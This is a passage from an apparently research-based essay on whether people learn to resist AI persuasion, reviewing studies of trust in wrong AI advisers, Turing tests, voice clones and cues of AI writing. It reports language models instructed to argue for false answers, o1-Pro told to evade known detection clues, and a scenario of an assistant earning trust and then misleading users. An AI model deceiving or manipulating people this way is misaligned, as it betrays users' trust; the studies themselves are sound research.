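Mobile internet is more recent than radio and television, and more like AI in form, since it reaches people individually on a device they carry everywhere. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) studied the spread of third-generation (3G) mobile networks, which made it practical to use the internet on a phone. They matched coverage maps to Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017, and compared regions that gained coverage at different times.

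On average, people approved of their government less once they had better access to mobile internet. This happened only where the state did not censor the internet, and the effect was stronger where the state censored newspapers and television. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them, while other opposition parties did not gain any.

Some of this change in opinion was learning rather than manipulation. After the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of documents about offshore companies, people in regions with 3G coverage became more likely to see their government as corrupt. If the government was corrupt, it would be odd to hope that people would stop responding to such news. The gains of populist parties are harder to classify because mobile internet carried both accurate and misleading reports.

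The main result is also an average over ten years in which regions kept gaining coverage, so it doesn't show whether the effect wore off as people got used to the internet. A network also carries thousands of competing senders, whose methods changed over the decade. Even if the effect had stayed the same size every year, users might have become more sceptical while the senders became more skilful.

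### Did audiences learn?

The persuasion rates that Wang calculated or collected show no downward trend from one generation to the next. We might expect such a trend if people had become steadily harder to persuade over the twentieth century.

| Election | Persuader | Persuasion rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1930 | Pro-government radio | 36.8 |
| Germany, 1933 | Nazi radio | about 9 |
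| United States, 1936 | Father Coughlin | 28.1 |
| Russia, 1999 | NTV | 65.4 |
| United States, 2000 | Fox News | 11.6 or 58, depending on the study |
| United States, 2004–2008 | Fox News | 27–28 |
| United States, 2016 | Twitter | 8.6 |

The table is weak evidence either way. The rates measure different things, such as votes for a party in one row and votes against one in another, and each persuader wanted a different change of mind. Economists may also be more likely to study a broadcaster that seems to have been influential, so the list probably leaves out many that persuaded nobody. This may partly explain why these rates look so different from the average of zero that Kalla and Broockman found for campaign contact in general elections. Another reason is that campaigns send leaflets to people who didn't ask for them, while Coughlin's listeners tuned in every week because they liked him.

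The changes in each effect over time are also hard to interpret. Coughlin's effect outlasted his broadcasts because people kept their opinions. Fox News grew more influential because more people watched and its coverage changed, even though each viewer may have been learning to resist it. Effects can also shrink for reasons other than learning. Coughlin's effect on Democratic votes fell when Roosevelt, whom he had attacked, died.

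None of these studies compared how much the same broadcast influenced experienced and new audiences. The Italian evidence comes closest, and experienced audiences there were influenced more, but their experience was not the kind this comparison requires.

A natural experiment could come closer to measuring whether audiences learn to resist if a broadcaster kept its message the same and reached some areas years before others. Researchers would compare the two groups soon after the late areas gained access. If opinion moved more in the late areas during their first year than in the early areas during their fifth, people in the early areas would have learned some resistance by then. Running this test on Fox News would require adjusting for the change in its slant, but repeated surveys might make the test possible for a future medium.

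### How long the lag might be

The fall in Fox News's persuasion rate gives the shortest estimate of *L* that the evidence supports. The rate was still high four years after the channel's launch and had halved by the eighth year. If learning caused all of the fall, resistance took between four and eight years to appear and removed about half the effect. The rate then stayed level until 2008, which suggests that the other half was unlikely to disappear soon.

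Institutions took longer to respond effectively to Coughlin. CBS took him to a national audience in 1930 and dropped him a year later, when he refused to tone down his attacks on bankers. He then bought time from individual stations and built his own network. In late 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters barred stations from discussing controversial subjects in sponsored programmes, and almost no station would sell him airtime after that. This was about nine years after he first reached a national audience and three years after the election he tried to swing.

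We can put these lags into the race model, using the earlier rough estimates that the best persuader moves an inexperienced person 13.9 points and improves by 1.1 points a year. The table shows the effect that would remain, in points.

| Lag | Half the resistance carries over | Three-quarters carries over | All of it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 8.6 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| 6 years | 10.3 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
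| 9 years | 11.9 | 10.9 | 9.9 |

The previous section found that carry-over matters more than speed when the lag is three years. When the lag is nine years, speed matters more. Raising carry-over from one half to three-quarters would then remove only 1 point, while cutting the lag to three years would remove 3.3. In the model, the persuaders of nine years ago moved people only 4 points, so even perfect resistance to them would help little against today's.

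These numbers are based on the assumption that AI persuasiveness has risen in a straight line for nine years, which likely overstates how persuasive the systems of 2017 were. If they were weaker, people have had even less to learn from.

The lag for AI could also be shorter than the one for Fox News. Journalists and researchers have warned people about persuasive chatbots almost since they first appeared, and a person can have more conversations with a chatbot in a month than most viewers had with any broadcaster in a lifetime. Viewers of a slanted channel may have taken years to notice the slant because each day's news looked reasonable on its own.

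Other differences point towards a longer lag. Coughlin could change his message from week to week, but each Sunday all his listeners heard the same words, whether or not these suited them. He also could not hear a listener's objection and answer it. A chatbot can, so someone with a good reply to one argument may be given another.

Radio station owners could remove Coughlin because he needed their stations and a few hundred of them could agree on a rule. Someone can run a persuasive open AI model on a laptop without such permission, so no similar group can shut it off.

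## Whether people grow harder to persuade as they gain experience with AI

The records of Coughlin's listeners and Fox News viewers can't show what any one person learned, because nobody controlled what they had heard before. Researchers who study AI advisers can control this by giving one person a reliable adviser and another a useless one, then having both advisers make the same claim and seeing who believes it.

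Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They got about half right, no better than guessing. They then chatted about five of the questions with "an advisor", usually for a minute or two each, and answered each one again. In most chats the advisor was a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true. The participants knew only that the advisor might not always be correct.

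The adviser built a track record over the first four chats. In the first experiment, it was right every time for some participants, half the time for others and never for the rest. In the fifth chat, it always argued against the participant's own answer, so the researchers could measure how much the record mattered.

### When people find out that the adviser was wrong

The first experiment used 123 psychology students at an American university, who saw the correct answer after every chat. When the always-wrong adviser disputed a correct answer that a student was very sure about, it persuaded the student 56 percent of the time in the first chat and 35 percent of the time by the fourth.

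Each of those two percentages comes from only about 18 students, because 37 students had the always-wrong adviser and it disagreed with each of them in two of the first four chats. In the third experiment, a similar fall from 61 to 42 percent could have been due to chance. The fifth chat gives firmer evidence, because the adviser disagreed with every student. In that chat, the always-right adviser persuaded 95 percent of students, the half-right adviser 80 percent and the always-wrong adviser 61 percent.

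The always-wrong adviser did better in the fifth chat than in the fourth because the researchers had saved the question each student was least sure about for last. Some of these students would have changed their answer anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as

(1 − *c*) ÷ 2

where *c* is here the student's confidence in the original answer, from 0 to 1. A student who is certain would never switch by chance, and one with no idea would switch half the time. Average confidence on the last question was 0.21, which gives about 40 percent. After four errors in a row, the adviser was still persuading some 21 percentage points more students than guesswork would.

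The students had noticed the errors. They gave the always-wrong adviser an average of 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most took its advice on the last question. The University of Bath described a similar gap between recognition and behaviour.

They were worse at working out why the adviser was wrong. They thought it about equally likely that it had made mistakes and that somebody had told it to mislead them. Which explanation they believe could affect whether what they learned carries over to later models, since a person who blames a fault in one model may expect the next version to have fixed it.

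### When nobody tells them

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 more students, but did not show them the correct answers. Without that feedback, the adviser's record made no difference. In the fifth chat, the always-right adviser persuaded 90 percent of students, the half-right one 88 percent and the always-wrong one 89 percent. The always-wrong adviser also did not become less persuasive during the first four chats.

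This also helps to rule out the possibility that the fall in the first experiment happened because the adviser got worse. Across the four experiments, the language model gave up its assigned answer in 0.8 percent of first chats and 9.0 percent of fifth chats, and it seldom persuaded anyone when it did. But if that had caused the fall, the adviser should have become less persuasive without feedback too.

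Without feedback, the students could still resist some false claims. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first chat, it won over 88 percent of students when it argued for the right answer and 54 percent when it argued for the wrong one. But its errors did not make them trust it less later. Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

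The students in the first two experiments may have differed because the experiments took place at different times. The third experiment removed this problem by randomly choosing which of 420 students got feedback. It was also a harder test for the adviser, because the last question was now one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 percent, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint stating which answer was correct. The table shows how many students the adviser persuaded in the last round.

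| | Adviser right four times (percent) | Adviser wrong four times (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67 | 21 |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38 | 48 |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25 | 6 |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19 | 16 |

Without feedback, the small differences between the two columns could easily be due to chance. With feedback, the persuasion rate was 21 percent instead of 48 among students who had talked to the always-wrong adviser. About 3 percent would have switched by chance, so feedback removed about 60 percent of the adviser's effect. The effect shrank by a similar share in the first two experiments, where the persuasion rate fell from 89 to 61 percent. After subtracting the roughly 40 percent who might have switched anyway, that is a reduction of a little under 60 percent.

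Each experiment used only one AI model, so none of them tested whether the students' resistance would work against a newer one. The experiments therefore don't justify using 0.6 as the carry-over in the race model. Students also learned to discount a bare hint much as they learned to discount a conversation, so they may have learned only how far to trust this source's answers. That would not help them judge a new source with no track record.

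### How a good record helps a persuader

Students learned from feedback to ignore a bad adviser, but also to believe a good one. In the third experiment, an adviser that had been right four times talked 67 percent of students out of a correct answer when they had seen proof of its record, and 38 percent when they had not. In the first experiment, where students were unsure of the last question, an adviser that had always been right before persuaded them of a falsehood 96 percent of the time.

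This is close to the case that worried Barnes, in which an assistant earns trust on things its user can check and then misleads them on something they can't. Learning from feedback protects people well against a persuader that is often caught lying, but it gives them no such protection against one that lies only when it matters.

The fourth experiment used GPT-5 instead of the earlier model and tested adults recruited online, with an average age of 37. Everyone received feedback. At the end, an adviser with a perfect record persuaded 90 percent of participants, compared with 55 percent for one that had been right half the time. One comparison showed a good record raising trust above its starting level, from 74 to 90 percent, but others were less clear.

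The AI won 83 percent of first disagreements, well above the figure for human advisers, which left little room for a rise. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and that people lose it only when they see evidence of errors. Many of the participants had probably used chatbots for some time before the experiment, but there was no sign in their first conversation that everyday use had made them wary.

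### A quiz with money at stake

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this, because its participants became harder to persuade without being told the answers. In February 2025, the researchers asked Americans to take a ten-question quiz while chatting with either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The best quiz takers and the best human persuaders won £10 bonuses, whereas Jones and colleagues paid nobody for accuracy.

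On the first question, quiz takers went along with Claude about 13 percentage points more often than with a human persuader. Claude's success rate then fell by about 1 point per question while the humans' held steady, so Claude was about 4 points ahead by the tenth. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 started about 7 points ahead of the humans from the first study and lost 0.8 points per question, enough to eliminate its lead.

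Claude's success fell by 1.58 points per question when it argued for the wrong answer. It fell by 0.45 points when it argued for the right one, a decline that could have been due to chance. The table gives a rough picture of the change by projecting these rates in a straight line from the averages for the whole quiz. Its last two rows use the measures of discernment and response bias defined earlier, where a bias below zero means people tended to go along with the persuader.

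| | First question | Tenth question |
|---|---|---|
| Went along when Claude was right (percent) | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Went along when Claude was wrong (percent) | 52.8 | 38.6 |
| Discernment (*d′*) | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| Response bias | −0.69 | −0.41 |

People became slightly better at telling good advice from bad, but also less inclined to follow any advice. If the small fall for right answers was only noise, discernment improved more, from about 1.14 to 1.50. Either way, this is a better result than Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found in most experiments on the Bad News game, where players became more suspicious but no more discerning.

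Liu and colleagues revealed the correct answers only after the quiz had ended, but many participants already knew some of them. People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent right on average, and on 12 of the 54 questions more than 90 percent of them were right. One question asked whether the longest river in South America was the Amazon or the "Oiticica", so participants could easily tell that an adviser arguing for the Oiticica was unreliable.

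The chats contain some evidence that this is how people learned. After staying at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, participants went along with Claude 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. The corresponding figures for human persuaders were 59.1 and 60.0 percent. If the gap with Claude arose only because these participants were more knowledgeable or more stubborn, a similar gap should have appeared with humans.

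In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants' own knowledge was a much worse guide. For each student, the researchers chose two questions that the student had confidently got right and two that the student had confidently got wrong. Even across the whole set of questions, 45 percent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were incorrect, so a student who disagreed with the adviser had little reason to think the adviser was wrong.

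Both studies therefore fit the idea that people learn to distrust an adviser once they are sure it was wrong, either because somebody tells them or because they already know the subject. The studies also differed in their models, incentives and number of questions, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

Claude's decline may instead have come from Claude abandoning its assigned answers more often. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the language model did this increasingly as the session went on, almost always when its assigned answer was false. Claude also had the whole quiz in its memory. If it began to give in more often on the questions where it was supposed to mislead, the results would closely resemble people learning to resist false claims. People may also have tired of Claude's style, since another model counted more repeated rhetorical habits in its messages than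 in the humans' messages. That should have made Claude less persuasive when it was right as well.

### Knowing the subject

If people learn mostly from errors they can recognise, they learn fastest about subjects they already understand, where they need the least protection. Jones and colleagues combined their four experiments and found that being right helped an AI persuader only against people who were already fairly confident. Someone who was 50 percent confident was almost as easy to move towards a false answer as towards a true one. At 90 percent confidence, the true answer had an advantage of about 17 points.

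Maynard wondered whether sophisticated users might be more vulnerable than others. In the first three experiments, students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting persuasion, and not clearly worse. Students who enjoyed thinking hard about problems resisted slightly better, by about 4 points for each standard deviation on a questionnaire measuring that trait. Few of these undergraduates called themselves advanced, so a study of physicists might find something different.

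### Opinions over several weeks

Both studies lasted less than an hour and asked questions that had right answers, unlike questions of opinion about immigration or climate policy. *Beyond One-Way Influence* describes an experiment in which 266 people each considered one controversial topic, and their views barely changed. The chatbot's stated position moved further, towards that of the person it was talking to. Chatbots in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues did move political opinions, but the effects were far smaller than the success rates in the quizzes. People may also learn differently when they care about the answer.

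*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) covered a longer period. In the spring of 2025, 770 Italian adults talked to the same chatbot once a week for four weeks. Each discussed one topic throughout: climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation. After each ten-turn conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how much it had changed their opinion and how convinced they remained of their original arguments. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep instead of donating to a related charity.

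*Talk2AI* describes the data and tests the questionnaires, but does not report how these ratings changed from week to week. Even if the ratings fell steadily, it would be hard to say why, because every participant talked to an AI. By the fourth week, people might have learned to resist the chatbot, heard all its best arguments about climate change, or already moved as far as they were willing to go. Climate news could also have changed their minds between sessions, and bored participants may give lower ratings to everything.

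*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, did include a control group. Its members, who did not talk to an AI, gave nearly the same opinions before and after, with a correlation of 0.94. The other groups' opinions shifted even when nobody had told the AI to persuade, so the same may have happened in the Italian study, where the chatbots were told to point out fallacies and stay on topic.

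Carrillo and colleagues also ended up with an unusual sample. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four sessions, and the researchers kept 770 after checking data quality. Anyone who came to distrust the chatbot and quit would be missing, and resistance would be easiest to see in those people. The platform also showed participants cards that encouraged them to demand details, offer counterarguments and question the chatbot's certainty, so they were practising resistance from the first day, unlike most chatbot users.

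Researchers could instead compare people who use chatbots every day with people who seldom do. But people who trust chatbots probably use them more, so heavy users might be easier to persuade than light users even if using chatbots had made every one of them more cautious. A fairer test would randomly choose some light users, pay them to use a chatbot daily for several months, and then compare their responses to an unfamiliar AI persuader with those of the light users who were not chosen.

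### Why feedback is often missing

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, resistance began to appear within four short chats. Resistance to Fox News took at least four years to appear, if it appeared at all. One likely reason for the difference is that the students in the experiment learned after every chat whether the adviser had been right. Outside the laboratory, people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know. They may find out late or never whether the answer was right, or be unable to tell because other causes also affected the outcome.

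Career advice often has the second problem. Suppose good advice on a CV raises the chance that an application leads to an interview from 10 to 15 percent. Somebody who sends 20 applications should expect three interviews with good advice and two with poor advice, but would still get three or more about a third of the time with poor advice. Each rejection multiplies the odds that the advice was poor by 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06, so 20 rejections in a row would only triple them. In the quiz, by contrast, each error doubles the odds that an adviser is always wrong instead of right half the time, so four errors multiply them by 16.

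The results of some health advice appear much sooner than others. A person who tries a chatbot's remedy for a blister will know within days whether the blister has healed, though it might have healed anyway. If the same chatbot recommends a diet to protect the heart, the result may take decades, and the person will never know how they would have fared on a different diet. By then, any lesson will apply to a chatbot that has been replaced many times.

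Politics has all of these problems at once. A voter persuaded to support a tariff may wait years for its effects, which will be hard to separate from those of interest rates, wars and everything else that affects an economy. The voter sees what happens under the policy the government adopted, but not what would have happened without it. Some political questions also have no correct answer to reveal, because they depend on how much a person values one thing over another.

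Voters do hear that a chatbot has misled them, but usually from their political opponents. In these experiments, the correct answer appeared on the screen and the students had no reason to doubt it. Jones and colleagues tested only this kind of feedback or none at all, so their results leave open whether people can learn from corrections when they only partly trust the source.

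## Whether people can recognise AI-written text and cloned voices

The students who learned to distrust a bad adviser dealt with the same source in every chat. People could protect themselves more broadly by becoming wary of any machine, but they would first have to recognise that they were dealing with one. Campaigns that use one in California and North Dakota must disclose it in their first text. Elsewhere, people rely on cues such as an odd phrase or a flat voice.

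Recognition matters most when a machine poses as somebody the listener trusts. A father who realises that the caller is not his daughter has no reason to send money. Recognition may matter less when the machine makes an argument, since people have so far found messages about as persuasive with an AI label as without one.

### Text and conversation

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people whether self-descriptions like those of job applicants, dating-site users and Airbnb hosts were written by real people or language models. In the main experiments, participants were right 50 to 52 percent of the time, about the same as chance. Neither payment for accuracy nor immediate feedback helped. The work began before ChatGPT appeared.

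But the participants agreed with each other more often than chance would explain, so they were not guessing at random. They took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author, though the models used them just as much. They took grammatical mistakes as a sign of a machine, though people made more of them. They were right to treat nonsense and repetition as signs of a machine, since the models produced more of both. A rule based on those two faults alone would have been right 58.8 percent of the time, so relying on the bad cues lost participants most of the accuracy they could have gained from the good ones.

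The researchers then trained software to predict which AI-written descriptions would seem human, and showed new participants the ones it picked. Participants judged 65.7 percent of these to be human-written, compared with 51.7 percent of the descriptions that people had written. When many readers rely on the same wrong cue, anyone who knows about it can use it to mislead them.

People can question a chatbot, unlike a dating profile. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a version of the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, with 284 participants drawn from psychology students and adults recruited online. In each game, an interrogator spent up to five minutes texting with a person and a machine at the same time, then picked the one they thought was human. When the researchers had instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, interrogators picked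 it over the real person in 73 percent of games. Without that instruction, they picked it in 36 percent. They were better at spotting ELIZA, a rule-following program from the 1960s, which they picked in 23 percent.

Because interrogators had to call exactly one partner human, a general tendency to answer "human" could not affect their scores. Signal detection theory converts the share of correct choices between two options into discernment with the formula

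*d′* = √2 × *z*(share correct)

Interrogators were right 27 percent of the time when GPT-4.5 was playing a character, so *d′* is 1.41 × (−0.61) = −0.87. People who could perceive no difference between the two partners would have a *d′* of zero. These interrogators did perceive a difference but mistook which partner was human, and they would have been right 73 percent of the time if they had reversed every answer.

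Most participants relied on unhelpful cues. They made small talk in 61 percent of games, and the reasons they gave for their verdicts were mostly about style and how the conversation flowed. They were more accurate when they considered how directly each partner handled questions, or when a partner did not know something that an AI would know. Asking about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Saying something strange to see how the partner would react was among the most successful strategies, but few tried it.

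Outside the laboratory, people usually talk to one partner at a time, and in that setting a tendency to assume the partner is human does matter. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. They identified their partner correctly in 68 percent of games overall but in only 60 percent of games against a bot. Having more text to judge may not help much. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 251 people compared real group discussions with simulated ones, and the length of the discussion had no significant effect on their accuracy, although the very shortest seemed hardest to judge.

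### Cloned voices

In January 2024 an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A magician had made the recording with software that costs as little as $5 a month. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the same company's software to clone the voices of 220 people. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners without mentioning AI, and asked whether both clips came from the same person. Listeners said a clone and its original were the same person about 80 percent of the time, but rarely said so of two real people who sounded alike.

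Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4 percent of the real voices and 60.8 percent of the clones. The clips averaged about five seconds, whereas the Biden call lasted 40. Barrington and colleagues found that longer clips were easier to judge, so people might do somewhat better with an actual call. They might also do worse, because a fraudulent caller supplies a story and a reason to hurry. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) notes that most studies of this kind use short clips without context.

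*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared clones with generic AI voices that did not copy anyone. Listeners could often spot the generic voices but were almost unable to tell clones from real people. The largest study of listeners, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), repeated an online listening game from 2021 with voices from 138 newer and older systems.

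The table gives the discernment and bias for these results. A bias below zero means that listeners leaned towards answering "human". The last two columns for Lavan and colleagues are their own figures, and the others are calculated from the average percentages.

| Study and AI voices | Listeners | Right about real voices (percent) | Right about AI voices (percent) | Discernment (*d′*) | Bias (*c*) |
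|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 300 | 67.4 | 60.8 | 0.73 | −0.09 |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices | 50 | 81 | 59 | 1.30 | −0.38 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 50 | 62 | 42 | 0.10 | −0.29 |
| Listening game, 2021 | 472 | 72.7 | 72.9 | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Listening game, 2026 (Müller and Choong) | 1,768 | 64.1 | 71.2 | 0.92 | +0.10 |

Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech, not worse at hearing fakes. But more suspicion alone should have helped listeners catch more fakes, because they would have answered "fake" more often. If discernment had stayed at its 2021 level while accuracy on real voices fell to 64.1 percent, listeners would have caught about 80 percent of the fakes. They caught 71.2 percent, so their discernment must have fallen too. The newest systems were harder to detect, with listeners catching 61.3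 percent of the voices from commercial services, compared with about 75 percent of those from one older type of system.

The change may not reflect what the public learned over those years, because the participants were volunteers who found the game online and some of the real recordings differed between the two years. Good fakes can also make people doubt real speech almost immediately. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 human recordings to two groups. Listeners who heard them alongside generic AI voices called 81 percent of them human, compared with 62 percent for listeners who heard them alongside cloned voices.

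Two smaller studies suggest that listeners notice more than their answers show. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 people marked the parts of recordings they suspected were synthetic. They detected fully synthetic speech less often than chance would predict, but still rated its quality differently from that of real speech.

The other study, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tested whether training could help people use what they hear to tell human voices from AI ones. Thirty Mandarin speakers spent about 12 minutes listening to stories labelled as read by a human or AI voice. Recordings of their brain activity showed different responses to human and AI speech after the training but not before. Their discernment hardly changed, rising from 0.27 to 0.34 for the best clones, a difference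 that could easily be due to chance. Their bias clearly changed, and Yang and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned to expect more AI voices because two-thirds of the training voices were AI-generated.

### What practice adds

Training has worked better with text, at least in one experiment. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, one by its human author and one by GPT-4o. People who learned after each pair whether they had been right chose correctly 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.4 percent for those who found out only at the end. Immediate feedback raised discernment (*d′*) from about 0.2 to 0.5.

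The group with feedback was also still improving. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5 percent with each pair, which implies the average reader went from about 55 percent correct at the start to about 75 percent by the end. This projection is rough because accuracy varied widely from one pair to the next.

Readers learned, among other things, to rely less on a misleading cue. They found the AI passage easier to read about 70 percent of the time, but assumed the more readable passage was the human one. Feedback weakened this assumption but did not remove it. Without feedback, people were least accurate when they were most confident, and in those cases they were wrong more often than right.

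Jakesch and colleagues found no benefit from feedback, and it is unclear why the results differ. The Czech readers saw the two passages side by side, which makes differences easier to notice. The researchers in the Czech study also set GPT-4o to always choose the most likely next word, which may have made its style unusually uniform. A persuader's messages would arrive one at a time and might vary more.

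Müller and Choong's game showed players the right answer after every clip. Accuracy rose from 67 percent in the first five rounds to 71 percent after the fifteenth, and stopped improving after about 20 rounds. Some of this small gain may not come from learning, since the people who kept playing may have been better listeners from the start.

None of these studies measured whether the gains lasted. Milička and colleagues tested readers in one sitting, and Yang and colleagues tested listeners a few minutes after training. A skill learned in one medium may also not help in another. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people could identify both AI faces and AI voices at better than chance, but being good at one did not mean they were good at the other.

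### Readers who are good at it

The strongest evidence that people can learn to recognise AI text comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. Nine freelancers each read 60 nonfiction articles, half written by professional journalists and half by GPT-4o from the same headlines. The four who did not use language models, or did not use them for writing, flagged 56.7 percent of the AI articles as AI-generated, but also about 52 percent of the human ones. They could barely tell the two apart (*d′* of about 0.1), yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The other five, who often used language models to write or edit, flagged 92.7 percent of the AI articles and 3.3 percent of the human ones (*d′* of about 3.3), without any training or feedback.

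Five people is a very small sample. But Russell and colleagues found the first of these experts by accident, then looked for four more people with a similar background, and all four did about as well. The result would be much less impressive if they had picked the best performers from a large crowd.

The five experts read 300 articles in all, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. Their accuracy is partly due to voting, an advantage that someone reading a message alone doesn't have. If each expert misses 7.3 percent of AI articles and their mistakes are independent, at least three of the five will miss the same article only about 0.35 percent of the time.

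The experts mentioned vocabulary most often, in 53 percent of their explanations. They recognised the words that language models overuse, while the other readers suspected any word that seemed fancy. The experts also noticed formulaic sentences, such as lists that always had three items, and articles in which everyone quoted sounded alike. The other readers expected human writing to be more grammatical than AI writing, but it was less grammatical.

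The researchers tested whether the experts could still detect AI articles when the model changed, using articles from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then from OpenAI's o1-Pro, which came out during the study. They also used software to paraphrase some articles, and told o1-Pro to avoid the clues the experts had described when writing others. The table shows the share of AI articles that the experts detected.

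| Source of the AI articles | Majority vote (percent) | Average expert (percent) | Weakest expert (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 92.7 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100 | 94.7 | 86.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 94.0 | 80.0 |
| o1-Pro | 96.7 | 79.3 | 16.7 |
| o1-Pro, avoiding known clues | 100 | 74.0 | 0 |

One expert accounts for almost all of the fall in the average. This person had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and when o1-Pro began to write informally, accepted nearly everything it produced as human-written. Another expert, who relied heavily on a mental list of overused words, did worse with Claude, whose favourite words were different, and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the human articles in that round as AI-written. The two experts who paid most attention to the flow of an article and to how natural the quotations sounded did as well with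 o1-Pro as with GPT-4o. Most of these readers therefore kept nearly all of their skill when the model changed, but one kept almost none, apparently depending on what each had learned to look for. However, all these models are now old, and developers have released several generations of stronger ones since o1-Pro came out in December 2024.

Experience with AI did not help in most other studies. Milička and colleagues found that people who often used language models were no better at the task, and Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from using chatbots or knowing about language models. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which the ability to reason through new problems predicted success, but time spent online did not.

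These results may conflict less than they seem to, because people use chatbots in very different ways. Someone who edits a chatbot's drafts for a living knows that a machine wrote every sentence and spends hours looking for faults. That provides far more ground-truth feedback than the Czech readers got from 17 pairs. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe pays attention to the recipe rather than the writing. Length may matter too, because the experts had articles of up to 1,000 words, while the Czech passages were about 100 words long, and a campaign text gives its reader even less to go on.

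### How long a cue stays useful

Vocabulary was the experts' most common clue, and the word "delve" shows how long such a clue can last. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) cites public remarks about its overuse of "delve" starting on 30 March 2024, so the clue took about 16 months to become widely known. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) reports that "delve" and "intricate" became less frequent in scientific preprint abstracts after March and April 2024, just as people were pointing them out.

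*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) tracked 17 words of this kind in papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction. By 2024, 11 of them were more than twice as frequent as in 2021 and 2022. By 2026, seven of those 11 had fallen below their starting level. A reader who memorised the list in 2024 would have found much of it useless two years later.

Writers may have started deleting the words, or newer models may have stopped producing them. The paper considers both plausible. The timing in 2024 suggests that writers changed first, since a person can drop a word immediately while a developer has to change a model. The difference matters for persuasion because nobody edits a chatbot's replies to a voter, so they would still contain the telltale words if only writers had changed. Once the models themselves change, the words disappear from those conversations too.

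The em dash also became publicly known as a sign of AI writing. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) found that its use in the discussion sections of clinical preprints roughly tripled after chatbots became available, and that 23.5 percent of these sections contained one by the third quarter of 2025. The paper warns against using it to judge any single text. As a rough example, suppose that 6.5 percent of preprints contained an em dash before chatbots and 19.5 percent do now, and that people's own habits have not changed. A third of the preprints with an em dash would then have had one anyway, so a reader who blamed AI every time would be wrong in one case out of three. That reader would also miss every AI-assisted paper without an em dash.

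How well the em dash works as a cue also depends on which model wrote the text. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) measured 12 models from five companies. Llama used no em dashes, while GPT-4.1 still used about seven per 1,000 words in long texts after being told not to use any. Russell and colleagues' experts believed that AI text tended to avoid dashes, and one cited dashes as evidence that a person had written an article. Within the same year, many people online were treating the em dash as a sign of AI.

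A well-known cue can also lead readers to wrongly accuse writers of using AI. When the experts mistook a human-written article for AI text, 31 percent of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, usually because the journalist had used a word they associated with AI, such as "crucial".

The conference papers also came to use a denser style and a wider vocabulary, and these changes did not reverse when newer models replaced older ones. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* says they lasted because nobody was trying to hide them. But the researchers detected them by analysing 44 years of papers with a computer, which a person reading one message could hardly do. If readers did learn to notice such a difference, writers and developers would have a reason to remove it, as they had with "delve".

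## How far people trust AI advisers because they are machines

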